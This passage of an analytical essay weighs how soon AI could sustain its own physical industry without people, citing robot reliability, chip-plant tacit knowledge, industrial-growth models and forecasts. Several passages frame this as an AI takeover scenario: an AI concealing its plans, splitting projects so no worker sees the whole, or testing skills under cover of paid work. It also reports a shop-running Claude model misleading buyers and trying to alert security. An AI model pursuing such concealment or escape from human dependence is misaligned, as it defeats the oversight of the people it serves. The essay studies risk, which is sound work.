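An average of 43 cars per remote assistant doesn't show how many cars can need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out thousands of traffic lights. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and the company said they got through more than 7,000 that day. But some cars first sent requests for a remote assistant to check, and so many requests came in together that the assistants fell behind. Cars sat in the road until Waymo suspended the service.

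Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that bring lunch to students, are far simpler than cars. Lee saw them in 2020 and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. In October 2025, eleven years after its founding, Starship announced that it had about 2,700 robots and had made 9 million deliveries. Lee can't say exactly why the robots still aren't everywhere, since they needed no major new technology. He suspects a mixture of the engineering needed to make them more reliable and easier to repair, the cost of maintenance workers, and thin profits.

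### How many calls for help?

It is easy to underestimate what a small need for help amounts to in a large fleet. Suppose 1,000 robots each need help once every 100 hours. Together they make ten calls an hour. The number of people busy at any moment is

calls per hour × hours per call

On average, the calls keep one person busy if each takes six minutes, and five if each takes half an hour. A million such robots would keep 5,000 people busy at any moment, and staffing that around the clock would take about 21,000 people working 40-hour weeks.

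On these numbers, thousands of remote helpers would almost be enough for Cotra's millions of robots. But Lee expects that many helpers would have to be on site, and a helper who travels two hours to each half-hour repair can handle only a fifth as many calls.

Without people, robots would have to answer the calls themselves. At half an hour per call, only five in every 1,000 would be busy repairing the others. The bigger problem is faults that robots can't fix. If they could handle 99 calls in 100, each robot would still have a fault they couldn't fix about once in every 10,000 hours. After 14 months of running nonstop, only about 37 per cent of the fleet would still be working. The AI would then need a factory to replace the rest, and that factory's machines would break down too.

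### Along the supply chain

An AI depends most immediately on its data centre, where software already handles many breakdowns. While training its Llama 3 model, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. Most came from faulty hardware. Software restarted the work, and only three interruptions needed significant intervention from engineers.

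Software can work around a broken chip, but a technician has to replace it. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that these chips last about five to seven years. If they last six, a data centre with a million of them would have to replace about 460 a day. The permanent staff need not be large. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that about 1,500 people were building OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, and that about 100 would work there once it was finished.

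Electricity grids are also highly automated from minute to minute. Software selects which power stations should produce more, and protective switches cut off a damaged line in a fraction of a second. A solar farm can run for days with nobody there. But people still do the repairs, driving out and climbing when a storm brings down a line. The United States has more than 100,000 line workers, and nuclear plants typically employ several hundred people each. Workers still wind the coils of large transformers mostly by hand, and buyers may wait years for a transformer.

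In a modern chip plant, software sends silicon wafers from machine to machine in sealed boxes on ceiling tracks, so people hardly carry anything. People install, adjust and repair the machines, and work out why a batch went wrong. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, employs more than 80,000 people, though many of them design processes or do office work. ASML, the Dutch company whose lithography machines print the finest patterns, ships its largest model in about 250 crates, and installing one reportedly takes 250 engineers six months.

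Automation varies more in mining, and small or underground mines tend to have less of it. At Rio Tinto's iron ore mines in Western Australia, driverless trucks carry the ore and driverless trains take it to port, while operators watch from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. In May 2025 the Chinese power company Huaneng put 100 driverless electric trucks to work at a coal mine in Inner Mongolia. Mechanics still service the trucks and change their tyres.

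One such place is Spruce Pine, North Carolina, which supplies much of the very pure quartz used to make the pots in which manufacturers melt silicon. Hurricane Helene stopped its mines in September 2024. Production resumed within weeks, after crews repaired roads, power lines and equipment. No AI system could have organised that recovery without people, because hardly any of the work was routine and no robots there could do it.

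Nobody appears to have counted the people along this whole chain. The figures above can't simply be added up, because they cover different companies and include work unrelated to AI. Cotra, whose figure of tens of millions is a guess, suggests starting with the share of TSMC's physical work that machines already do. One difficulty, raised by the moderator, Collier, is that the chips and power that support AI are hard to separate from the rest of the economy. For example, a chip plant needs solvents, the solvent maker needs pumps, and the pump maker needs steel.

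### Tacit knowledge in a chip plant

Chip making also shows why machines and manuals might not be enough. An advanced chip goes through roughly a thousand steps over about three months, and a small fault at any step can ruin it. Engineers learn that a particular machine drifts after cleaning, or that a certain pattern of defects usually comes from a worn seal. Much of this tacit knowledge is hard to put into words, and some was never written down because nobody thought it worth recording. AI Impacts says it passes between engineers through apprenticeship and experience, and that other organisations have found it hard to copy.

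Intel dealt with this problem through a policy called Copy Exactly. A new plant reproduces the plant where engineers developed the process, down to details such as pipe lengths. The engineers didn't know which of these details affected the chips, so they copied nearly all of them. Because nobody had this knowledge, an AI couldn't get it by interviewing the staff or reading their e-mails. It would have to copy a working plant or run experiments to find out which details matter.

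TSMC's factory in Arizona gives some idea of how hard the knowledge is to move. In 2023 the company delayed production by about a year and blamed a shortage of skilled workers to install the equipment. It brought experienced technicians from Taiwan and sent hundreds of American engineers there to train. The plant began production in late 2024, and a TSMC executive said the share of its early chips that worked was slightly higher than at similar plants in Taiwan.

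So the knowledge was transferred through people. The case partly supports both Lee and Cotra. It supports Lee because TSMC owned every manual and still needed experienced staff on site. It also counts against his guess that restarting the industry could take decades, although the Arizona team had working plants and living teachers to learn from.

Lee expects that fabs have already automated most routine tasks and keep people mainly to fix machines. Cotra thinks automating the rest would still be profitable, because demand for AI chips exceeds what TSMC can make. Fabs record enormous amounts of data about their machines, which should help an AI learn to diagnose faults, but they record much less about what engineers do with their hands to fix those faults.

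AI Impacts argues that an AI which killed everyone would be gambling its survival on skills it had never tested, and that people would surely notice if it tested them first by making its own chips and running its own grid. A commenter on the post objects that AI Impacts never looks at the problem from the AI's side, and so misses obvious partial solutions. One might be to hoard chips and run them gently. I also think the point about detection is weaker than it looks, because if Cotra is right about the profits, companies will ask AI systems to run chip plants. The AI could then test its skills openly while its owners paid for the mistakes.

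### AI that works through people

Until robots can do this work, an AI could ask people to do it. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, tried this on a small scale in 2025 with Project Vend. For about a month, a Claude model ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers over the office messaging system. It had no body, so Andon Labs' staff bought the goods and filled the fridge.

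The physical side worked without much trouble, and most of the failures were errors of judgement. Customers talked the model into giving discounts. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and told buyers to send money to an account that didn't exist. The business started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. At one point the model wrote that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that it couldn't, it tried to alert the company's security staff.

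Newer models with better tools ran the shop more successfully in a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, and the shop mostly stopped losing money. The AI agents were still easy to manipulate. The Wall Street Journal installed a similar machine in its newsroom, where reporters persuaded the agent to give away its stock and to buy a PlayStation and a live fish.

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to real shops. An agent called Luna opened one in San Francisco in April, after advertising jobs, interviewing applicants by phone and choosing two people to hire. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. Another agent ran a café in Stockholm, where baristas made the coffee and had to deal with the deliveries. The Associated Press reported that the agent ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. Hiring people turned out to be one of the easier parts of running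 a business, although these agents had a company to sign the lease and handle legal matters.

Some websites now let AI agents hire people. RentAHuman, which launched in February 2026, lists people who will run errands, attend meetings or take photographs for an AI. Many more people signed up than there were jobs. A Wired reporter who signed up found that much of the work was publicity for AI start-ups, which suggests that people were behind many of the requests.

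Anthropic's Project Fetch, from November 2025, tested whether AI could help people with a more technical job. Eight employees who weren't roboticists split into two teams and tried to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. That team completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball entirely by itself. At one point the Claude team's robot charged towards the other team's table, and an organiser had to grab it and switch it off.

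Most of the difficulty in Project Fetch was in connecting to the robot and writing programs for it, which language models are good at. Laboratory work depends more on manual skill. In a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through a series of biology tasks. Everyone could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025.

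Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference too small to be meaningful. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. On one basic technique, for example, 69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6 times.

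The trial was therefore too small to rule out a useful benefit from AI advice. It gives stronger evidence that advice did not replace practice, because over 90 per cent of both groups failed to finish. A novice can read a correct instruction and still contaminate a sample or misjudge whether a step has worked. The AI could also respond only to what the novice told or showed it. Newer models might do better, especially if they watched through a camera and corrected people as they worked, but there seems to be no comparable trial of the models released in 2026.

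An AI without robots can hire experts instead of relying on novices. Contract laboratories, for example, made and tested Claude's protein designs. The trial is therefore a better guide to Cotra and Lee's world of workers with earpieces than to an AI that buys services from experts. In Cotra and Lee's world, replacing an experienced technician with someone willing but untrained could take months of training, and the AI might have to do this for thousands of specialised jobs at once.

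An AI that hires experts may have to tell them more than it would tell someone running a simple errand. A courier who shuts a car door learns almost nothing about the company that pays, but a skilled engineer often has to know what a part is for to make it work, and may ask. AI Impacts argues that winning over all the people with the relevant skills would be much harder than persuading a small group of the AI's choosing, because the experts work for many companies in many countries. An AI could split a project so that nobody saw the whole. But if the pieces didn't fit together, as often happens the first time, somebody would have to see enough of the project to find out why.

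## Economic models of machines that build more machines

An AI that works through people can expand only as fast as it can find, persuade and train them. Several researchers have calculated how fast industry could copy itself without human labour, and they estimate that with machines like today's it would double in about a year. Because their models assume that AI and robots can already do every job, they help estimate how long an AI would take to build its own industry once it had capable robots, but not when it would have them.

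### A machine that makes machines

Imagine an economy with a single product, a machine that makes more machines of the same kind. In a year each machine makes 0.8 of a new one, and a tenth of the stock wears out. If every new machine goes straight to work, the stock grows by 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, or 70 per cent a year. Anything that grows continuously at a rate *g* doubles in

ln 2 ÷ *g*

where ln 2 is about 0.69. At 70 per cent, that is almost exactly one year.

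The same machines would multiply far more slowly if their owner sold most of what they made. If she kept only a fifth, the stock would grow by 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.1, or 6 per cent a year, and take nearly 12 years to double. Today's economies are in roughly this position. Binder says we consume about four-fifths of what we produce because extra factories are of little use without workers to staff them.

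Wear and installation delays also slow growth. If half the machines wore out each year, as they might with Lee's unreliable elbow motors, growth would fall to 30 per cent and the doubling time would rise to 2.3 years. If machines lasted well but each took a year to install, growth would be about 42 per cent and the doubling time 1.6 years.

Companies shipped close to 10,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Going from 10,000 robots to 100 million takes a little over 13 doublings, which would take about 13 years at one doubling a year, or 27 at one every two years.

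Lee, who is usually the sceptic about robots, expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all of a person's physical abilities to between 100 million and a billion affordable, repairable robots. That is close to one doubling a year. He also accepts that costs fall fairly predictably once production is growing. He and Cotra disagree mostly about whether the robots needed to start that doubling exist yet.

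### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar wrote *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) for the research group Forethought, and they call it a rough note. They expect growth in three stages, starting with AI systems that direct human workers. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, by multiplying three guesses:

- workers could become about twice as productive, since the best in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average;
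- firms could become about three times as productive, as the best-run ones already are;
- the manual workforce could double, as people whose office jobs AI had taken moved into it.

The product is 12, rounded to 10. This estimate is probably too high. If good workers tend to work for good firms, multiplying the first two numbers counts some of the same advantage twice. Doubling the number of workers would also require more machines, or extra shifts on the existing ones. In the biology trial, AI advice did not make up for a lack of practice.

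In the second stage, robots run the factories and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways. The first uses US manufacturing, which in 2022 added about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the note prints both figures as billions). At that rate, manufacturing would take about two years to produce value equal to that of its buildings and equipment. They think round-the-clock work would more than make up for the cost of labour, and that better management by AI might cut the time by a factor of two to four. They settle on a doubling time of roughly a year or less.

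Davidson and Hadshar's second estimate, which they trust less, starts with a manual worker who earns $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the average pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But the price of a robot includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. To double the number of robots quickly, somebody would have to build new factories, which now takes a year or two each. They therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it to about one because AI would replace the people who design and manage production.

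They expect later doublings to be faster, since goods usually get cheaper as firms make more of them. In most of the industries they looked at, costs halved after output doubled one to five times, and they assume that halving the cost of robots would double the robots' growth rate. If the first doubling took a year and the time per doubling halved after every three doublings, 13 doublings would take less than six years instead of 13.

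This kind of extrapolation can't continue for long. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10¹⁴ robots, about a billion times the number of humanoids companies had ever made. Extending the cost trends that far gives a final doubling time of a few days on cautious assumptions, a few hours on moderate ones, and less than a second on optimistic ones. The last result is absurd, so the trend must break down somewhere, but the calculation doesn't show where.

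The third stage is nanotechnology, and its maximum speed is estimated from how fast living things reproduce. Some bacteria double in hours, but Davidson and Hadshar doubt that anything so simple could build complex machines, so they prefer to use animals with brains. A fruit fly takes about a week to become an adult and can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so one pair could become about 200 flies in eight days, doubling roughly every 29 hours. Rats take about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar base their estimate of "days or weeks" on these figures.

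Fruit flies show that matter can arrange itself into something complicated very quickly, but they eat sugars and proteins that other organisms have already made, while an industry has to start from rock. Duckweed is a better comparison because it needs only light, air, water and dissolved minerals, and can still double in about two days. But duckweed can only make more duckweed, and Drexler's calculations left open whether anyone could build a nanofactory that makes other things.

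### What every industry buys from the others

Binder's estimate is much more detailed. It uses the US input-output tables. The latest full set describes 2017 and covers 402 industries. An entry for aluminium smelting, for example, might give the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds. Wassily Leontief, who developed input-output analysis in the 1930s, used it in 1945 to project American steel needs for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points.

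John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything. Suppose it has two industries, machines and steel. Making $1 million of machines a year requires $1 million of existing machines and uses up $400,000 of steel, and making that steel requires another $600,000 of machines. Together, $1.6 million of machines produces $1 million of new ones a year, or 62.5 per cent of the stock. If a tenth of the stock wears out each year, the economy grows at 52.5 per cent a year and doubles in 1.3 years. Counting only the machines in the machine factories would give a doubling time of nine months.

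Binder does this for all the industries at once. If *x* lists the output of each industry, he looks for the highest growth rate *g* that satisfies

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *Ax* is what industries use up in production, *Dx* replaces worn-out equipment, and *gBx* is new equipment. Nothing is left for consumers. The calculation also finds the best mix of industries. In Binder's longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, machinery grows from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent of output, while robots account for only 1.4 per cent and data centres for 0.5 per cent.

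Robots are such a small part of this economy that making them cheap hardly speeds up its growth. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. But the economy can't double in six weeks, because it also has to copy its buildings, machine tools and power stations.

The table shows how his result changes as he adds complications, with plants running day and night except for maintenance and other unavoidable stops.

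| What the model includes | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 85% | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and computing | 79% | 0.9 years |
| Poorer ores and a replacement for fossil fuels | 70% | 1.0 years |
| Time to build and install equipment | 59% | 1.2 years |
| Some consumption by people | 32% | 2.2 years |

At the hours American plants actually work, free labour would give 61 per cent growth and a doubling time of 1.1 years.

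Binder slightly overstates how robust fast growth is to higher costs. His August 2026 essay claims that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth. But in his own series, the doubling time at current working hours rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years if robots cost ten times as much and replacing each worker takes ten times as much computing. Growth would still be very fast, but about two-fifths slower.

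Binder and Forethought both arrive at about a year, but their agreement is also weaker evidence than it might seem, because both start from how much US industry produces per dollar of equipment. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and an early contributor to his project for suggesting the approach.

### Starting from today's factories

The one-year figure is for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates the fastest way to shift to that mix without letting anyone's consumption fall. He measures progress by energy output, because everything requires energy, and building power stations takes a lot of equipment.

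| Energy output compared with today | Plants at current hours | Plants running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

These times leave out construction delays, which would realistically raise the 2.4 years to about four. Dismantling existing buildings and equipment for reuse would save a few months at most, because most of it is either already in use or is housing.

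Robots multiply much faster than the rest of the economy at first. In the day-and-night case, the model reaches 20 million robots after about four years. Growing from 10,000 to that number would take 11 doublings, in the time it takes energy output to double once or twice. Existing industry can supply the materials and machinery for the first robots, so production doesn't have to wait for earlier robots to provide them.

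These times assume a planner who always invests in the right place and starts with robots that work well. Real investors would hesitate and make mistakes, so the times are closer to a minimum for present production methods than to a forecast. Binder also says that a mature automated economy might not exist at the start and early construction would probably be slower.

An AI acting secretly would have far less than a whole economy to work with. In a simpler version of the model, a separate, fully automated industry that receives 13 per cent of US output as investment matches the rest of the economy in about five years. With only 0.1 per cent, or roughly $30 billion a year, it takes about twelve, so a much smaller investment adds only about seven years. But somebody would probably notice mines, power stations and factories growing for twelve years, and Yudkowsky's week-long scenario depends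 on nobody noticing.

### Full automation is an assumption

Binder's main assumption is full automation. He writes that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that this "may be right". The economists Trammell and Korinek also conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth. Neither result makes full automation more likely. Grilo (2026) writes in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little information about how likely it is. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators of AI-driven growth and finds "no decisive evidence of takeoff at present".

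The assumption also leaves out most of the experiments. When a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked about chip production, Binder replied that he was assuming the research needed to create AI and robotic workers was already finished. Any trial and error needed to get a robot to repair a pump, or to get a chip plant running without its engineers, would add to the times he gives.

That reader worried that an extremely complex industry with long lead times might not double every year, however much money went into it. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the equipment a growing economy needs, and that firms can make up for long lead times by starting more plants earlier. He conceded that a bottleneck inside a larger industry might not show up in the tables.

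The tables probably hide some bottlenecks. They list purchases for about 400 industries, but the figures for how much equipment each industry needs come from only about 70 broad groups. A chip plant therefore gets the average for its group, which includes firms that assemble much simpler electronics. The model also treats the United States as a closed economy, so it can't show that the most advanced lithography machines all come from one Dutch company. Dollar figures also leave out tacit knowledge. They can show that a plant spent $200 million on a machine, but not that the machine is useless until someone who has installed one before adjusts it.

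Construction delays are less of a problem for Binder's model, because he tests their effect. If buildings took an average of two years to become useful after the materials went in, growth with plants running day and night would fall from 79 to 49 per cent a year, and the doubling time would still be only 1.4 years. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he replaces his two general delays with a separate one for each industry, and the result hardly changes.

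### Running out of copper and oil

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* includes the objection that producing 30 times as much would take more of the resources now in use than the world has. Thirtyfold growth takes about five doublings, so on Binder's figures the shortage would arrive within a decade or so.

Binder replies that mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output, so even much more expensive mining would slow growth only slightly. Declining ore quality matters most for copper. The ore that miners dig contained about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 per cent now. He estimates that an economy ten times as large would be digging ore with about 0.15 per cent copper, using over three times as much equipment per ton of copper. Below about 0.1 per cent, the copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them might take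 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But aluminium is plentiful and can replace copper in most wiring.

Oil is harder to replace. Binder calculates that building a fourfold larger economy by present methods would use up most of the remaining oil. If the economy ran on nuclear power instead, the doubling time would rise from 0.9 to 1.4 years. With solar panels and four hours of battery storage, it would be 1.5 years. A reader objected that four hours isn't nearly enough, and Binder agreed, so the solar figure is too optimistic.

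Another reader asked who would buy all this output. One reply was that the owners might be in an arms race, with no obvious limit to how much they would want. The question matters for predictions about a human economy, but an AI building an industry for itself would not need customers.

### One task in twenty

Binder also argues that if robots can't do everything, people who lose their other work could do the tasks that remain. If one task in 20 still requires a person, the same workforce could support 20 times as much production. That is a little over four doublings, and he thinks we will probably have automated the remaining tasks by then.

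Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, reach a more cautious conclusion from a similar starting point. Automation helps largely because machines improve quickly and people don't. But if production needs every task, the tasks left to people are "weak links" that limit total output. In Binder's example, output can grow 20 times but no further until somebody automates the last task. Binder and Jones and Tonetti therefore disagree about how long that would take. Binder gives no evidence for his guess, and the last tasks left to people are likely to be the hardest to automate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, review nine arguments against very fast growth, including production bottlenecks and the pace of automation, and don't find them decisive.

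Lee objects that the last 1 per cent of the work is spread over every mine and building site, which could make the room for growth much smaller than Binder's arithmetic suggests. If a mine employs ten people to keep it running day and night, and robots learn to do 99 per cent of their work, the remaining work would fill a tenth of one job. But if the robots might need help at any moment, someone has to be there. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes four or five people, so the mine could cut its staff by only about half.

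Binder could reasonably answer that the mine could grow. One person on duty could look after a mine ten times the size, as long as the robots' problems rarely happened at the same time. Lee's objection is therefore weaker for mines, ports and factories, which can get bigger, than for power lines and telephone poles, where more output means more places to visit.

Neither version helps an AI that has to survive alone, because Binder's 20-fold growth depends on people moving into jobs robots can't do.

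### NASA's factory on the Moon

An industry can also depend on parts that it can't make. Binder's equation has no minimum size, so in his model half a chip plant makes half as many chips, when in reality it would make none. So an AI that started small would have to do without many of the industries in his tables.

In the summer of 1980, a group at the University of Santa Clara studied how complete a small industry could be. Their design, published in NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), was for a factory on the Moon that would dig up lunar soil and build copies of itself. Freitas (1981) describes it growing from a 100-ton "seed". *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), the study's chapter on the factory, discusses its need to maintain and repair itself.

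The group called a factory *closed* if it could make everything needed to copy itself. Such a factory has to obtain enough of every chemical element it uses, and make every part fast enough to keep up with its own growth. To prove that the factory could make every part, the group would have had to list them all, down to each type and size of screw, spring and washer, and show that the factory could make each one. They didn't compile the full list, but argued that closure was plausible. They also considered shipping computer chips from Earth, and compared such parts to vitamins, which a body needs in small amounts but can't make.

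Importing some parts, known as vitamins, works well for a space agency because chips are light and the rest of the factory is heavy, but it works poorly for an AI without people because growth would stop if the shipments did. If each 100-ton copy of the factory needed 5 tons of imported parts, ten doublings would take more than 5,000 tons of imports. Measuring closure by weight is also misleading, because a robot that is 99.9 per cent home-made by weight still can't move without its chips.

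The lunar design does suggest how an AI could make closure easier. The group chose simple methods of making parts so that the factory would need fewer kinds of machine. On Earth, an AI could similarly use older types of chip, which don't require the most advanced lithography. These would do less computing for the same electricity, but Binder's test with tenfold costs suggests that an automated economy could use them and still double in about two years. However, even old chips need very pure silicon, special gases and precise optics, and nobody seems to have worked out the smallest set of industries that could supply them all. *Self-replicating systems* (Vontiesenhausen and Darbro, 1980) outlined a 20-year programme to develop and demonstrate self-copying machines, but NASA never built the factory.

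For an AI that only has to survive, closure (the ability to make every part its machines need) matters more than speed. Each machine in the one-product economy needs to make just 0.1 of a new machine per year to replace those that wear out, an eighth of what it can make. Such an AI could tolerate expensive copper, slow construction and poor chips, all of which would hold back an economic boom, but it couldn't go without a part for longer than its spares lasted.

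## What forecasters expect, and how earlier forecasts turned out

Calculations of how fast machines could multiply assume robots that can already do every job. Nobody can calculate when such robots will exist, so forecasters rely on judgement, and they disagree by decades. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient by early 2036, meaning that it could keep copying itself if every human died. Lee puts the chance of this happening by 2046 at less than 10 per cent.

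### Ten years or fifty

In January 2026, Cotra asked in Planned Obsolescence whether AI systems could carry on for centuries if a plague killed every human in the first quarter of 2036. She thinks they probably could, and they might be able to within five years. When Cotra and Lee debated the question later that year, Lee said twenty years was the earliest that sounded plausible to him. His median was fifty years, and he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it would never happen.

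Lee is more sceptical about robot bodies than about AI's intelligence. He had written that he wouldn't be surprised if AI systems had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but he didn't expect them to have enough good bodies, given his doubts about hands and repair. Some advantages of the human body may depend on biology. He points out that aeroplanes outdo birds in some ways, but engineers are nowhere near building something that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a bird.

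Cotra thinks robots are held back more by poor control, and she expects physical work to follow the same pattern as mental work. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess with separate, specialized methods. Later, developers automated coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time by training on a broad range of examples. She expects general-purpose robots to learn mining, construction and repair in a similar way. The robot trials support her view that control is a serious problem, but they were too short to test Lee's concern about wear.

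Cotra and Lee also seem to disagree about how many robots an AI would need. Cotra talks about millions, while Lee estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to mass use, by which he means 100 million to a billion robots. Starting from 10,000 robots and doubling every year, the total would reach five million in nine years and a billion in nearly seventeen. So Cotra's date is just about achievable with ordinary industrial growth, if good robots go into production almost immediately and a few million are enough.

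Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* suggests that such growth is possible but would soon need new suppliers. It estimates doubling times of 10 to 16 months for mature types of robot, based on the growth of comparable products. But the supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement, currently limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year. That is roughly 30 times present output, or five doublings. At that limit, making five million humanoids would take ten years. A new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries.

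Cotra and Lee are closer on tacit knowledge, since he agrees that companies will try to automate the most valuable work in chip plants.

Cotra finds it hard to assign a very low probability to superintelligent systems inventing tiny self-copying machines instead of relying on robots. So even if humanoid robots made no progress for several years, she would still have some reason to expect self-sufficient AI earlier than Lee does.

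### What would change their minds

Cotra and Lee gave similar answers when asked what they would look for over the next two or three years. Cotra wants to see graphs of how fast robot hands are improving and how many humanoids companies are making. She also wants to know whether anyone could build an excellent hand for $100 million. If so, the problem would be cost, which usually falls with experience; if not, someone would still have to work out how to make one. She would expect self-sufficiency to come later if general-purpose robot control stopped improving.

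Lee would watch the number of humanoids, what they can do, and especially their price and how easy they are to repair. If their numbers grew quickly while their hands were still poor, he would take that as a sign he was wrong.

Cotra and Lee disagree about specialised machines. Cotra would count any machine that takes over a job in the chain that produces AI, whatever its shape. Lee expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs while a person does the rest, so these machines could improve rapidly without bringing self-sufficiency any closer. The count of people that Cotra wants would help to settle this version of the dispute over the last unautomated tasks, especially if someone repeated the count every few years.

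Forecasters have only guesses at present about how many people AI would need. Cotra guesses tens of millions now and perhaps only thousands later. Lee first said that a society run by AI through people with earpieces would need tens of millions of them, then said he didn't know whether it was millions or hundreds of millions. He argues that a thousand can't be right, because an AI that needed only a thousand bodies could use bad robots and keep replacing them. If each robot broke down once a week, a thousand robots would need about 140 repairs a day, while ten million would need 1.4 million.

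### From automated research to automated industry

Cotra's short timeline for physical work depends on a forecast about research. In a later Planned Obsolescence post, she applies her three thresholds (adequacy, parity and supremacy) to AI research as well as AI production. She thinks that within the next couple of years AI systems will be able to make at least some progress in AI research without people, and she wouldn't be totally shocked if they already could. But her best guess is that if people stopped doing the work today, AI agents would get hopelessly stuck within weeks.

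She thinks it could take another couple of years for AI to contribute more to the research than people do, and less than a year after that for people to become a hindrance. That makes about five years in total. She expects the resulting systems to learn new skills, including how to operate robots and make chips, from a tiny fraction of the data that AI needs now. The main tasks left before AI production could work without people would then be to put AI in enough places and build enough machines for it to control.

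Some forecasters now expect the research part to go faster than this. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project all forecast that AI would probably replace human AI researchers during 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with AI causing most of the increase.

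*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, argues that forecasts like these rely too much on benchmarks. He says data from inside OpenAI and Google show that the tasks AI completes in messy real work are much shorter than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. His criticism also applies to Cotra's route, since research that speeds up robotics would have to succeed in real laboratories and workshops.

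Even if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, their date isn't a forecast of when AI will be self-sufficient. *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi's review of the new forecasts, distinguishes the time until AI has a particular ability from the time until it affects the physical world, takes over, or kills everyone. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a high risk of AI takeover within three years. But in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) defines takeover as AI systems being in charge the way people are now, which could happen while people still ran the power stations.

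### Forecasts of robots and nanotechnology

Small changes in a question can shift forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and separately when they would be able to do every occupation. The median answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the two dates should have been much closer together. Both questions include physical work, but they are about when suitable machines could be built, which might be long before anybody had built enough of them.

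The same page mentions a combined forecast from the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold that gave a 50 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. One of Metaculus's questions on general AI includes a physical test in which the system must assemble a model car by following the instructions, but a robot could pass that test without being able to keep a mine running for a year.

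Forecasts of full automation are closer to what Cotra means. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil, one of the economists who reviewed the objections to explosive growth, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation, only a few years later than Cotra's date. However, Erdil puts the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent. He expects AI to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed by the end of 2027. *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, which is a scenario and not a set of probabilities, has household robots becoming about as reliable and widespread between 2028 and 2030 as Waymo's cars were in 2025, which would mean a working service in a handful of cities.

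Forecasters have published fewer numbers for molecular manufacturing. In a 2015 review, Open Philanthropy was uncertain whether it was feasible. In 2022 the researcher Ben Snodin made what he called a "wild guess" that advanced nanotechnology had a 1 to 2 per cent chance of arriving in the next couple of decades if transformative AI didn't come first. That condition excludes the case that matters most here, so his guess doesn't contradict Yudkowsky, who expects a superintelligence to invent the technology. Both assessments are older than CBN's first published experiments with carbon, and nobody seems to have published a revised estimate since.

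### How earlier forecasts turned out

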